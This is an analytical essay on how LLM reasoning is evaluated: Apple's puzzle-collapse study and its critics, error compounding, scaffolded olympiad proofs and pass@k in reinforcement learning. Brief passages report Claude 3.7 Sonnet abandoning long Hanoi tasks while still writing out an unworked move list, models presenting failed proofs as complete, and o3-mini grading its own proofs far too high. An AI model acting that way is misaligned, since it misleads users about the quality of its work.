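Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim is hedged, but it is about a method and is based on a handful of checkpoints. They also acknowledged that their puzzles are a narrow slice of reasoning tasks. Their original abstract, published on Apple's website, ended by raising "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities". They removed "crucial" and "true" in the revised version.

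In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching artificial general intelligence "seem truly remote", although Apple had tested o3-mini and not o3. He limited the claim to language models and thought other forms of deep learning might do better. He conceded that the argument is weakened by the fact that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, but answered that we build computers to be more reliable than people. It is reasonable to expect reliability from a product, but that is a different question from whether a model can reason, because a person who makes a mistake at move 150 was still reasoning.

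Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus that Apple was not arguing that people have no limits. He was persuaded because the algorithm hadn't helped the models and their written thoughts did not look logical.

ITPro called the paper "a huge blow for the 'reasoning' crowd", and PPC Land reported "fundamental limitations" as a finding, without the "may". Tech Brew (2025) stayed closer to the results, but it listed o1 among the models tested, which the paper does not. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models* said the reactions made it sound as if the paper had toppled the whole industry, which it called "far from true".

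### How a small error rate becomes a collapse

To move the largest of n disks, a player has to move the other n − 1 out of the way, then move them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, whatever the size of the puzzle, it gets the whole solution right with probability p^(2ⁿ − 1).

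| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success. If the model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 77% with eight disks to 60%, 36%, 13% and finally 2% with twelve. The model is equally good at choosing a move throughout, but a graph of its success rate against the number of disks falls steeply. A collapse is therefore not enough to show that the model has reached a level of difficulty at which it stops reasoning.

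This explains only part of what Apple found. Squaring R1's 18.2% success rate with eight disks gives about 3% with nine, or less than one success in 25 attempts, which fits its results. Claude's results don't fit, because Marcus read its success rate with seven disks as a little under 80%, so it should have succeeded about 60% of the time with eight, but it almost never did.

The position of the first mistake also suggests another cause. With ten disks, it typically came at around move 100. Shojaee and colleagues point out that this is only a tenth of the way through, so the model hadn't run out of room for its output. That is right, but compounding errors would produce the same result, since a model that makes one mistake in a hundred moves will go wrong at about that point however long the list is. However, a steady error rate can't explain why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with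 twelve disks when it had got past move 100 with ten.

In another check, the researchers ran R1 without randomness in its output. It still collapsed, at eight disks instead of nine, and they concluded that random sampling was not the main cause. But without randomness, a model gives the same answer to the same puzzle every time, so a success rate of 18.2% has to become either 0% or 100%, and 0% was more likely.

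Other researchers have measured how errors build up in long outputs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes a test in which models had to write only the first part of the solution to the ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly labelled. Accuracy collapsed as that part got longer, and the pattern fits an accumulation of small random errors better than a failure of reasoning. In the tests for *LongProc* (2025), the error rate per item usually rose as the output got longer. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on repetitive tasks stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops faster than it would if errors were independent, because earlier steps make later ones more error-prone. Claude's results look much like this. Most likely, the models had the right method but applied it less accurately as the text grew.

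### LeCun's argument about compounding errors

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has used the same formula since 2023 to argue that models which generate one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

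The formula assumes that all tokens are equally likely to be wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from an error. Arbuzov and Dong (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the others become more predictable as the text goes on. If only 500 of the 10,000 tokens matter, and the model gets each of those right 99.9% of the time, the answer is correct 61% of the time.

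That calculation overestimates the chance of a correct answer if the important tokens are also the difficult ones. If all the errors fall on those 500 tokens, each is wrong 2% of the time, and the chance of a correct answer falls back to almost zero. The better reply is that a reasoning model can notice a wrong step in its chain of thought and go back to correct it. Arbuzov and Dong also point out that a model tends to make different mistakes each time it answers, so a majority vote over several answers removes many of them. Apple's scoring didn't allow for corrections within the final list, where one bad move made the whole answer wrong.

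*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) gives a newer theoretical version of LeCun's argument. Under idealised assumptions, a model's advantage in choosing the right step decays exponentially along one unbroken chain. The analysis also implies that splitting the work into segments, and starting each one fresh, stops this decay from accumulating.

LeCun still rejects the idea that language models will reach human-level intelligence, calling it "complete BS" in a lecture on April 1, 2026. But Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports different reasons from his argument about compounding errors. He argued that these systems are helpless in the physical world because they can't predict what their actions will do, and that AI needs "world models" that learn from video and other sensory data. Showing that errors needn't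 compound would therefore not answer his current argument. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build world models.

### What the replies to Apple changed

The most widely shared reply was a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). Alex Lawsen, who said that Claude Opus had done most of the writing, had to correct an arithmetic error in the first version. Marcus later dismissed the comment as AI-generated, full of errors and written as a joke. Some of its points were still good, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the puzzles that two of those points were about.

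One objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to write out. At roughly ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for at most twelve disks. Fifteen disks would need about 330,000 tokens, so no model could have solved that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But the models had already collapsed at eight or nine disks, and the 255 moves needed for eight disks take up only about 2,600 tokens.

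Lawsen accepts this and argues that the models chose to stop. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". In an independent rerun of the test, when there were nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote a wrong list of moves without working them out. Giving up like this would explain why the chains of thought got shorter. It also makes the wrong lists weak evidence about what Claude can do, since it wasn't trying to solve the task. But it doesn't explain the mistakes with seven or eight disks, and anyone who needed the list would still not have it.

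Lawsen's other successful point was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. It is unclear whether Apple used that boat for those sizes, but if it did, it marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. The main text gives a capacity of three for all the larger puzzles, but the original appendix gave that capacity only for up to five pairs, which suggests a bigger boat for six or more. Shojaee and colleagues reply that six or more pairs need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle, and they have dropped those sizes. They don't say which boat they had used.

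The correction makes little difference to the result, because the models were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable. Apple's case is arguably strongest here. In the independent rerun, models did much better on the same puzzle under its usual names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", so the unfamiliar vocabulary had made it much harder, as in Mystery Blocksworld. Under the usual names, they sometimes gave the right answer even when their chain of thought hadn't reached it, so they had probably memorised it.

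Lawsen also noticed that the Blocks World prompt required the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a valid one. The prompt in the revised paper no longer contains the word "minimum".

In his own experiment, Lawsen asked models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the moves for fifteen disks, instead of listing the moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran only a few trials. Apple's study had also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so at least for that model, the better result doesn't come from using a newer model.

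Shojaee and colleagues object that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and that a maths teacher who sets an integral wants to see the student's working, not what a computer can do. Reciting a well-known program is indeed weak evidence of reasoning. But if the models already know the algorithm, their failure to list the moves is not a failure to find the solution, and it is no surprise that putting the algorithm in the prompt didn't help.

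To address this objection, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and supplying the algorithm again made no difference. However, that algorithm is a search that tries possible moves one after another and backs up at dead ends. Carrying it out by hand could take far more steps than the 24 moves needed to swap four red and four blue checkers, so the models had to do much more than follow a fixed list of moves.

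### A million moves without a mistake

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly from Cognizant's AI Lab, changed how the model was prompted. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1-mini, a small, non-reasoning OpenAI model.

Their software called the model separately for each move. Every prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it. The model replied with the next move and the new position. The software put these in the next prompt and left out the rest of the history.

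For each move the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

where k is the required lead. At 99.9% accuracy and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so the whole run succeeds 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row would be zero for all practical purposes. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

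Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 sample positions, it never got the same position wrong twice. The software also threw out answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were often signs of confusion. One move still took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for that move, the model read one peg from the wrong end and took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. *LEAD* (2026), another study of step-by-step prompting on Hanoi and Checker Jumping, also requires the model to write out each new position, which helps distinguish a badly chosen move from a badly recorded one.

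GPT-4.1-mini solved the puzzle as part of a larger system. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, while the software stored the position and counted the votes. The software also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, but it didn't check whether moves were legal, so the model did work out all the moves. The result shows that the model can carry out one step of a known procedure very reliably when it is given only that step.

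Apple hadn't tested GPT-4.1-mini, but it had tested o3-mini, whose accuracy had collapsed. Meyerson and colleagues also measured other models on single moves, and o3-mini made the fewest errors of the commercial ones. Error rates hardly changed as the researchers added disks, unlike when models wrote one long answer. This suggests that the problem was the length of the text, not the size of the puzzle.

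Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether any of this counts as reasoning. The method needs a task that someone can split into small steps, each with an answer that is easy to compare with others, and plenty of useful work doesn't meet those conditions. In a smaller experiment, they had the model split the task itself. With enough votes, the system got every multiplication of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of those with six-digit numbers.

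### A robot and newer models

Marcus (2026) wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that a Tufts University study replicates, extends and "very much vindicates" Apple's paper. In that study, *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. They compared π0, a model that turns camera images and a written command into movements, with a hybrid that uses a conventional planning program to choose the moves and neural networks to carry them out. With three blocks, the hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best version of π0 succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and π0 never succeeded.

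The comparison is useful for robotics but is weak evidence about Apple's result. The basic version of π0 got only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi", without the rules, and had to work out the rest from 300 demonstrations, none of which showed a complete four-block game. The hybrid learned from just 50 demonstrations of simple stacking, which is impressive, though people had labelled the states in them. π0 is also much smaller than the models Apple tested, and it doesn't write a chain of thought.

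More importantly, Duggan and colleagues trained a version of π0 to follow instructions from a planner, and gave it a correct plan. It also failed with four blocks. Planning can't have caused this failure, so it is no evidence for Marcus's view that such models can't reason their way through longer puzzles. The robot may simply have made mistakes moving the blocks. Three blocks take seven moves and four take fifteen, so if each move is equally likely to fail, a 34% success rate with three blocks would fall to about 10% with four.

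According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the hybrid also took only 34 minutes to train, compared with more than a day and a half for π0, and used about 1% as much energy. These savings are a good reason to use planners in this kind of work, whatever language models can do.

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues published a closer follow-up to Apple's study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They tested Hanoi, River Crossing, Checker Jumping and six other puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Their models included GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, along with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the original study. They report that accuracy still starts high and then drops abruptly as puzzles get harder, often by more than half, and that longer reasoning doesn't reliably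 help. The pattern therefore persisted in models newer than those of early 2025, although none of the models tested is among the leading models of late 2026.

Their interpretation is less convincing. They define the point of collapse as the puzzle size at which accuracy falls fastest, but any falling curve has such a point. They also assume that a model that really reasons would get worse gradually, and that an abrupt drop is a sign of pattern matching. But under the formula they give for compounding errors, even a careful solver with a tiny error rate would show an abrupt drop in accuracy as the number of disks rises.

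Newer models may collapse at a higher number of disks. In the comments on Marcus's article about the Apple paper, one reader reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved eight disks, and another reported success with nine, but single successes don't show how reliable a model is. The limit probably won't move very far, because each added disk doubles the number of moves. A model that makes errors a tenth as often will still collapse with about three more disks.

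## Olympiad proofs in 2025: the same exam passed by an old model and by new ones

Listing the moves of a well-known puzzle mostly tests whether a model can avoid slips, but in a mathematics olympiad the model also has to find the method. Contestants get six problems over two days and must prove their answers. Each proof is worth up to seven points, so the maximum is 42. In 2025 researchers tested language models on two of these contests soon after the exams, and reported very low scores in March and gold-medal scores in July. Several models took the July exam in more than one way, so all four cells of the two-by-two table can now be filled with numbers.

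### Six models at the US olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave six reasoning models the problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of the problems' release. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-pro, DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model tried every problem four times. The researchers told the models to give all the steps of the proof and warned that human judges would grade it. Two judges marked each proof without knowing which model had written it. All the judges had been members of national olympiad teams or had reached the final stage of selection for one.

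The best model, R1, averaged 2.0 points out of 42, or just under 5%, and o3-mini came last with 0.9. None of the nearly 150 proofs earned full marks. These scores were strikingly low because models of this kind were already doing about as well as top students in contests that ask only for a number. The judges found leaps of logic, and essential steps dismissed as trivial. A model's four attempts at a problem also tended to repeat the same wrong approach. Every attempt presented the problem as solved, whereas people who fail to solve a problem usually know it.

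Petrov and colleagues concluded that "current LLMs are inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks". That was accurate for those six checkpoints with that prompt. They also suggested that existing training methods might be insufficient, naming GRPO, the reinforcement learning procedure behind R1. They hedged this claim about method, but six poor results are weak evidence for it.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro within a week of the exam, and it earned about a quarter of the marks when the same team graded it. The prompt hadn't changed, so nearly all of this gain came from the new model. The gain doesn't show that o3-mini or R1 could have done better.

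The revised version of the paper covers eleven models, the best of which averaged about 30%. It also uses a higher token limit for some of the original models, so its scores aren't perfectly comparable with the earlier ones. The top score is six times higher than before, but the new conclusion still includes the phrase "severe limitations current LLMs face", although "current LLMs" now refers to a different set of models.

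### Gemini 2.5 Pro picks its best proof

*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and other public models on the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), this time using a procedure meant to improve their proofs. Each model wrote 32 proofs per problem and compared them in a knockout tournament, and human graders scored the winner. Gemini averaged 13.3 out of 42 points over four runs, while a bronze medal required 19.

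Even that score depended heavily on selection. One of the judges looked through some of the raw proofs and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without selection. To see why it helps, suppose a model proves a problem correctly in 5% of its attempts (an invented figure). If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 32 is correct is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. But the model then has to recognise the correct proof, and selection can't improve one that is nearly right.

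### A scaffold that checks and revises

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, used the same model with a scaffold that does both:

1. Gemini writes a solution. The prompt puts rigour ahead of the final answer and tells it to report partial results instead of guessing.
2. Gemini reviews and improves its draft. It could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and nearly always ran out in the first step, so this step gives it a second allowance.
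3. Gemini gets the solution again with a prompt that makes it a strict grader. It goes through the proof step by step and lists critical errors and gaps in justification, without trying to fix them.
4. Gemini reviews this list and removes complaints that are mistaken.
5. Gemini revises the solution in light of the remaining complaints, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a solution once it has passed the check five times. It rejects one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

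The five checks matter because a single check can miss a mistake. If each one missed a given error 30% of the time, independently of the others, all five would miss it about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But one model does all the checking, and it may miss the same error each time. Huang and Yang didn't measure how often their checker was wrong, though they say it seldom missed critical errors.

Gemini solved five of the six problems this way, without web search, code or other tools.

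| Problem | Average with best-of-32 selection, out of 7 | With Huang and Yang's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Solved, with a hint |
| 2 | 0.0 | Solved, with a hint |
| 3 | 5.0 | Solved |
| 4 | 3.3 | Solved |
| 5 | 4.0 | Solved |
| 6 | 0.0 | Not solved |

Huang and Yang gave one-sentence hints for two problems. After Problem 1 they added "Let us try to solve the problem by induction", and for Problem 2 they suggested analytic geometry, which means working with coordinates. They argued that these techniques are so standard that a larger system would have assigned an agent to try each one anyway, so the hints mainly reduced computation. That claim about a larger system was a prediction, and apart from Problem 6, these were the two problems where Gemini had done worst in MathArena's test.

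They later tested the prediction by running the scaffold without hints. Gemini again solved five problems, though at a higher cost, and xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 also solved five. Grok 4's result is especially surprising because it had averaged only 5.0 points in MathArena's test. Many of its first answers there were very short, often just a final answer with no explanation, and a model that doesn't write out a proof will score badly even if it could have found one.

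### The gold medals

On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' conditions, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools. Unlike OpenAI, Google DeepMind had entered the competition. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) announced its result on July 21.

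Google's system scored 35 points, the president of the IMO confirmed in a statement quoted in AFP's *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025). The Sun's *Humans outperform AI at top maths contest despite gold level scores* gives the same figure for OpenAI's system. Five human contestants scored all 42 points. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that a gold medal required 35 points, or five perfect solutions, and that none of the gold-level AI systems solved Problem 6. The paper describes another system, which solved the other five problems with computer-checked proofs.

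The public models' modest results had encouraged some people to dismiss the technology. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* complains that, one day before news of the medals broke, these people took the results to mean "look at the pathetic AIs". The medals refute the claim that language models can't write olympiad proofs. Petrov and colleagues had called only for substantial improvements, and a new model's success four months later is compatible with that.

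### The table with numbers in it

GPT-5 came out in August, after the exam, and was tested on it both ways. It can therefore serve as the new model, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the old one. Five correct solutions are worth 35 points if each gets full marks.

| Model | Best of 32 attempts | Generate, check and revise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3 | Five solutions, worth 35 |
| GPT-5 | 16.0 | Five solutions, worth 35 |
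| Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model | Missing | 35, with each company's own set-up |

Elicitation raises Gemini's score by 21.7 points (top row). Replacing Gemini with GPT-5 adds only 2.7 points (left column), which could easily be chance on an exam with six problems. The models' scores don't differ in the right column, but that may be because all of them could solve five of the problems and none could solve the sixth.

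At the USAMO, by contrast, the gain came from a newer model. Petrov and colleagues used the same prompt for every model, and the newer Gemini model raised the best score from 5% to about 25%. New models and better elicitation both produced large gains in 2025, and someone who looked at only one of these exams would have wrongly credited one of them with most of the year's progress.

The third row is incomplete. The medals don't show how much of the 35 points came from new weights and how much from the way each company ran its system. They are also weaker evidence that a new model was needed than they seemed, since a public model from the spring could reach the same level with a good scaffold.

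### How firm is the elicitation effect?

The hints in Huang and Yang's first version inflate the gap a little. Excluding the two hinted problems, the scaffold still solved three, worth 21 points, while MathArena's procedure averaged 12.3 on the same three. The later runs without hints are better evidence that Gemini didn't need them. But those runs came after solutions had appeared online, and people who know a problem's answer can help a system unintentionally, for instance by deciding when to give it another try.

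Grading is a more serious difference. MathArena's marks came from human judges who didn't know which model they were grading, and Google's came from the IMO. Huang and Yang checked their own solutions, and a reply quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* says they spent "some time to carefully check" them. They published the proofs, so others could look for mistakes, but a strict grader might still have taken off a few points. Graders would have had to reject about three of the five proofs to bring the scaffold's 35 points down to MathArena's 13.3.

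An independent test on another contest supports them. On problems from the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, which is for university students, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the scaffold and 57.7% without it. This is the same comparison as in the top row, but the model received no hints and the scaffold's inventors did not grade the results.

The scaffold also uses a lot of computation. A proof that passes needs at least seven calls to the model (one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it), and difficult problems take many more. For Problem 3, Huang and Yang started from 20 separate attempts. MathArena's procedure was costly too, at about $108 for each run through the six problems. These tests didn't compare the two at equal cost, so we can't say how much of the gain came from checking and revising and how much from using more tokens. Both count as elicitation, but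 most people would call only the checking and revising better prompting.

Exposure to the problems is the least worrying explanation for Gemini's IMO results. The model was already public when the exam took place, and both groups tested it within days. Balunović and colleagues acknowledge that a company could in theory update a closed model in that time, but training takes much longer. Exposure is harder to rule out for GPT-5, which was released in August, after the exam. But if GPT-5 had seen the solutions, we would expect it to score higher than the 16 points it got in MathArena's test.

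### Were the models of March just badly prompted?

Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model won gold in July with the same kind of technology as the six models tested in "Proof or Bluff?", but their weights differ from those of o3-mini and R1. Their medals therefore don't show what the older models could have done. Concluding from the medals that the paper was wrong about its six models, and that those models had only needed better prompts, is misattributed success.

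Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a more careful version of the argument. In March, its writer looked at what models like o3-mini could do and wrote that they had much of the "raw material" for several USAMO problems, and that minor improvements would probably be enough. When Deep Think solved one of those problems, the writer described it as "simply realizing this latent potential". Because the prediction came before the result, it is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But if the minor improvements included further training, a new checkpoint realised the potential, and the prediction was about how the method would develop. It doesn't show whether any prompt would have got a good proof out of o3-mini.

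Huang and Yang's result is much better evidence for a prompting explanation, but only for the models they ran. Those were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, none of which were among the original six. Concluding from their success that o3-mini could have done the same with better prompts would repeat the mistake of generalizing from the models tested to others.

The older models might have failed even with the scaffold, which works only if the model can tell a good proof from a bad one. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the USAMO proofs, and gave them the marking scheme and a correct solution, which Huang and Yang's checker never gets. Both models gave scores that were far too high. o3-mini gave its own proofs an average total of 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. A scaffold built on such a checker would probably accept wrong proofs in the first round.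 This evidence isn't conclusive, because a stricter prompt might have made the checker better. R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough hardware can still test the original R1 with the scaffold.

Gemini's success with a scaffold doesn't mean MathArena's score of 13.3 points was wrong. A student who asks the model for a proof and gets one answer back will see something closer to the unfiltered result, which would have been poor.

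### The olympiad in 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each reported full marks at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants managed this, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The companies received the problems after the human exam and had to submit solutions within a time limit, and Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organisers graded them. An investor also reported 42 out of 42 for systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI in an informal test, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These results come from new models on a new exam, so they don't settle anything about the models of 2025.

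NVIDIA's entry did less well but is more informative, because the company published almost everything about it. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 points, one above the gold cutoff, with official grading. The system follows the same basic plan as Huang and Yang's scaffold on a far larger scale. Three checkpoints of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. Two of the checkpoints then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it got the top mark in all 16 judgments. Otherwise it revised the most promising ones, for up to eight rounds. The run took about 4,800 GPU hours and generated 2.3 billion tokens.

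Two of the checkpoints had extra training on proofs, so the medal reflects both new weights and heavy elicitation. In experiments on other problems, Moshkov and colleagues found that adding a second checkpoint solved problems the first couldn't, while doubling one checkpoint's attempts helped little. But when they let the system keep computing past the deadline, it produced a better answer to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians unofficially gave this answer four points out of seven, while the submitted proof had earned one.

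The run also shows that repeated checks by similar models aren't independent. The system's own judges and a separate jury of models both gave it a total of about 32 points, which was about two points too high, and both gave too much credit to the same two proofs. That error is small compared with o3-mini's, but it means that even good model graders can't fully replace human ones, and that the grading of an AI result is still part of the evidence for it.

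### A new paper about an older model

People now look for failures in research mathematics instead of the olympiads. In early 2026, eleven researchers published First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own work whose answers had never been public. The best public systems they tried, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, got nearly all the questions wrong.

In June 2026, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined why in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*. They had no access to those two systems, so they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and older model, for eight proofs on three of the questions. None was correct, and each relied on an important claim that the model had not justified. One proof assumed that two probability measures were equivalent and called this "a fundamental result", although it is false and was the point the question was testing.

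The title refers to large language models, but the data are eight single attempts by one cheap model, Flash, with no scaffold. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee say that Flash "is not the model First Proof tested" and that its failures may not carry over. They found that Flash's references were mostly real, whereas First Proof reported that the stronger systems had invented citations. Readers who see only the title or a citation of it will probably take the result as a description of the models of mid-2026.

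The study does usefully describe one kind of error and how hard it is to catch. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee built a tool that searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known" and asks a language model whether the claim needs support. It found the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, Gemini 2.5 Flash had used a real theorem or formula where it doesn't apply, without any such phrase. Huang and Yang's checker looks for unjustified steps of every kind, so it might have caught more of these errors, and Gemini 2.5 Flash might then have repaired some of its proofs. Running the model with that checker would provide the missing comparison for these eight failures.

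## Reinforcement learning: a new ability or better access to an old one

Huang and Yang got Gemini 2.5 Pro to write olympiad proofs without changing its weights. Companies that build reasoning models do change the weights, but largely by training a model on its own answers. This makes it hard to tell whether the training gives the model a new ability or makes it use an old one more often. OpenAI keeps the design of o1 and o3 secret, so outsiders can't settle the question for those models, which some critics don't count as language models at all. But outsiders can download a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained on text, and compare it with a reasoning model trained from it.

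The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem, often eight or sixteen, and a program marks each one right or wrong by checking the final result or running tests on the code. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, without anyone showing the model how to solve the problem.

### One right answer in a hundred

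Both sides of the dispute rely on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take a base model that solves a certain problem once in 100 attempts:

| Attempts (k) | 1 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@k | 1% | 15% | 47% | 92% | 99.997% |

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n samples, where n is at least k. If c of the samples are right, the estimate is

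1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. With four samples, one of them right, three of the six possible pairs miss it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% straight into the first formula would give 44%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

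*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a base model, gives a reason for testing base models with many samples per problem. Their answers vary a lot and often have formatting errors, so a model can easily fail a single attempt at a problem it sometimes solves.

### Can a model solve a problem it gets right 1% of the time?

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 attempt out of 100. A programmer with a good set of tests can run 256 attempts, discard the ones that fail, and usually end up with a working program, so for that programmer the model can solve the problem. A student who asks once will almost always get a wrong answer. Asking 256 times won't help a student who can't recognise the right answer, and neither will a majority vote if one particular wrong answer turns up in 30 samples out of 100. Pass@k therefore measures the model together with a perfect checker.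 In the earlier notation, whether the base model m₀ passes under some elicitation e depends on whether e may include 256 attempts and a way to pick out a correct one.

Guessing also scores well when k is large. Every answer in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a popular test of reasoning models, is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of 64% on each problem. With no limit on k, any model that gives every text some probability above zero counts as able to solve every problem. Saying that a model can solve a problem is therefore meaningful only if the tester states a limit on k.

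### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The mathematics experiments used base models from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The experiments on programming and on geometry questions with pictures started from models that already had some further training. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

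The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up with them, and usually overtook them, when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the largest base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves and tested it on 821 competition problems that they had kept out of the training set:

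| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but it can no longer solve problem B, which the base model sometimes could.

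Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. With many attempts at each of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

They concluded that the trained models' reasoning is "bounded by" the base model. The coverage results support this for the models they tested, but there is less evidence that every reasoning path already exists in the base model. They tested that claim by measuring the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, using two problems with 16 answers each. Their tables also contain exceptions. On MATH500, all six versions they trained with different algorithms scored slightly above the base model at pass@256, though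 the base model's score of 96.2% left little room to beat it.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to "current" methods and leave open whether much more training would change the result. This caution is sensible because they tested only fairly small models.

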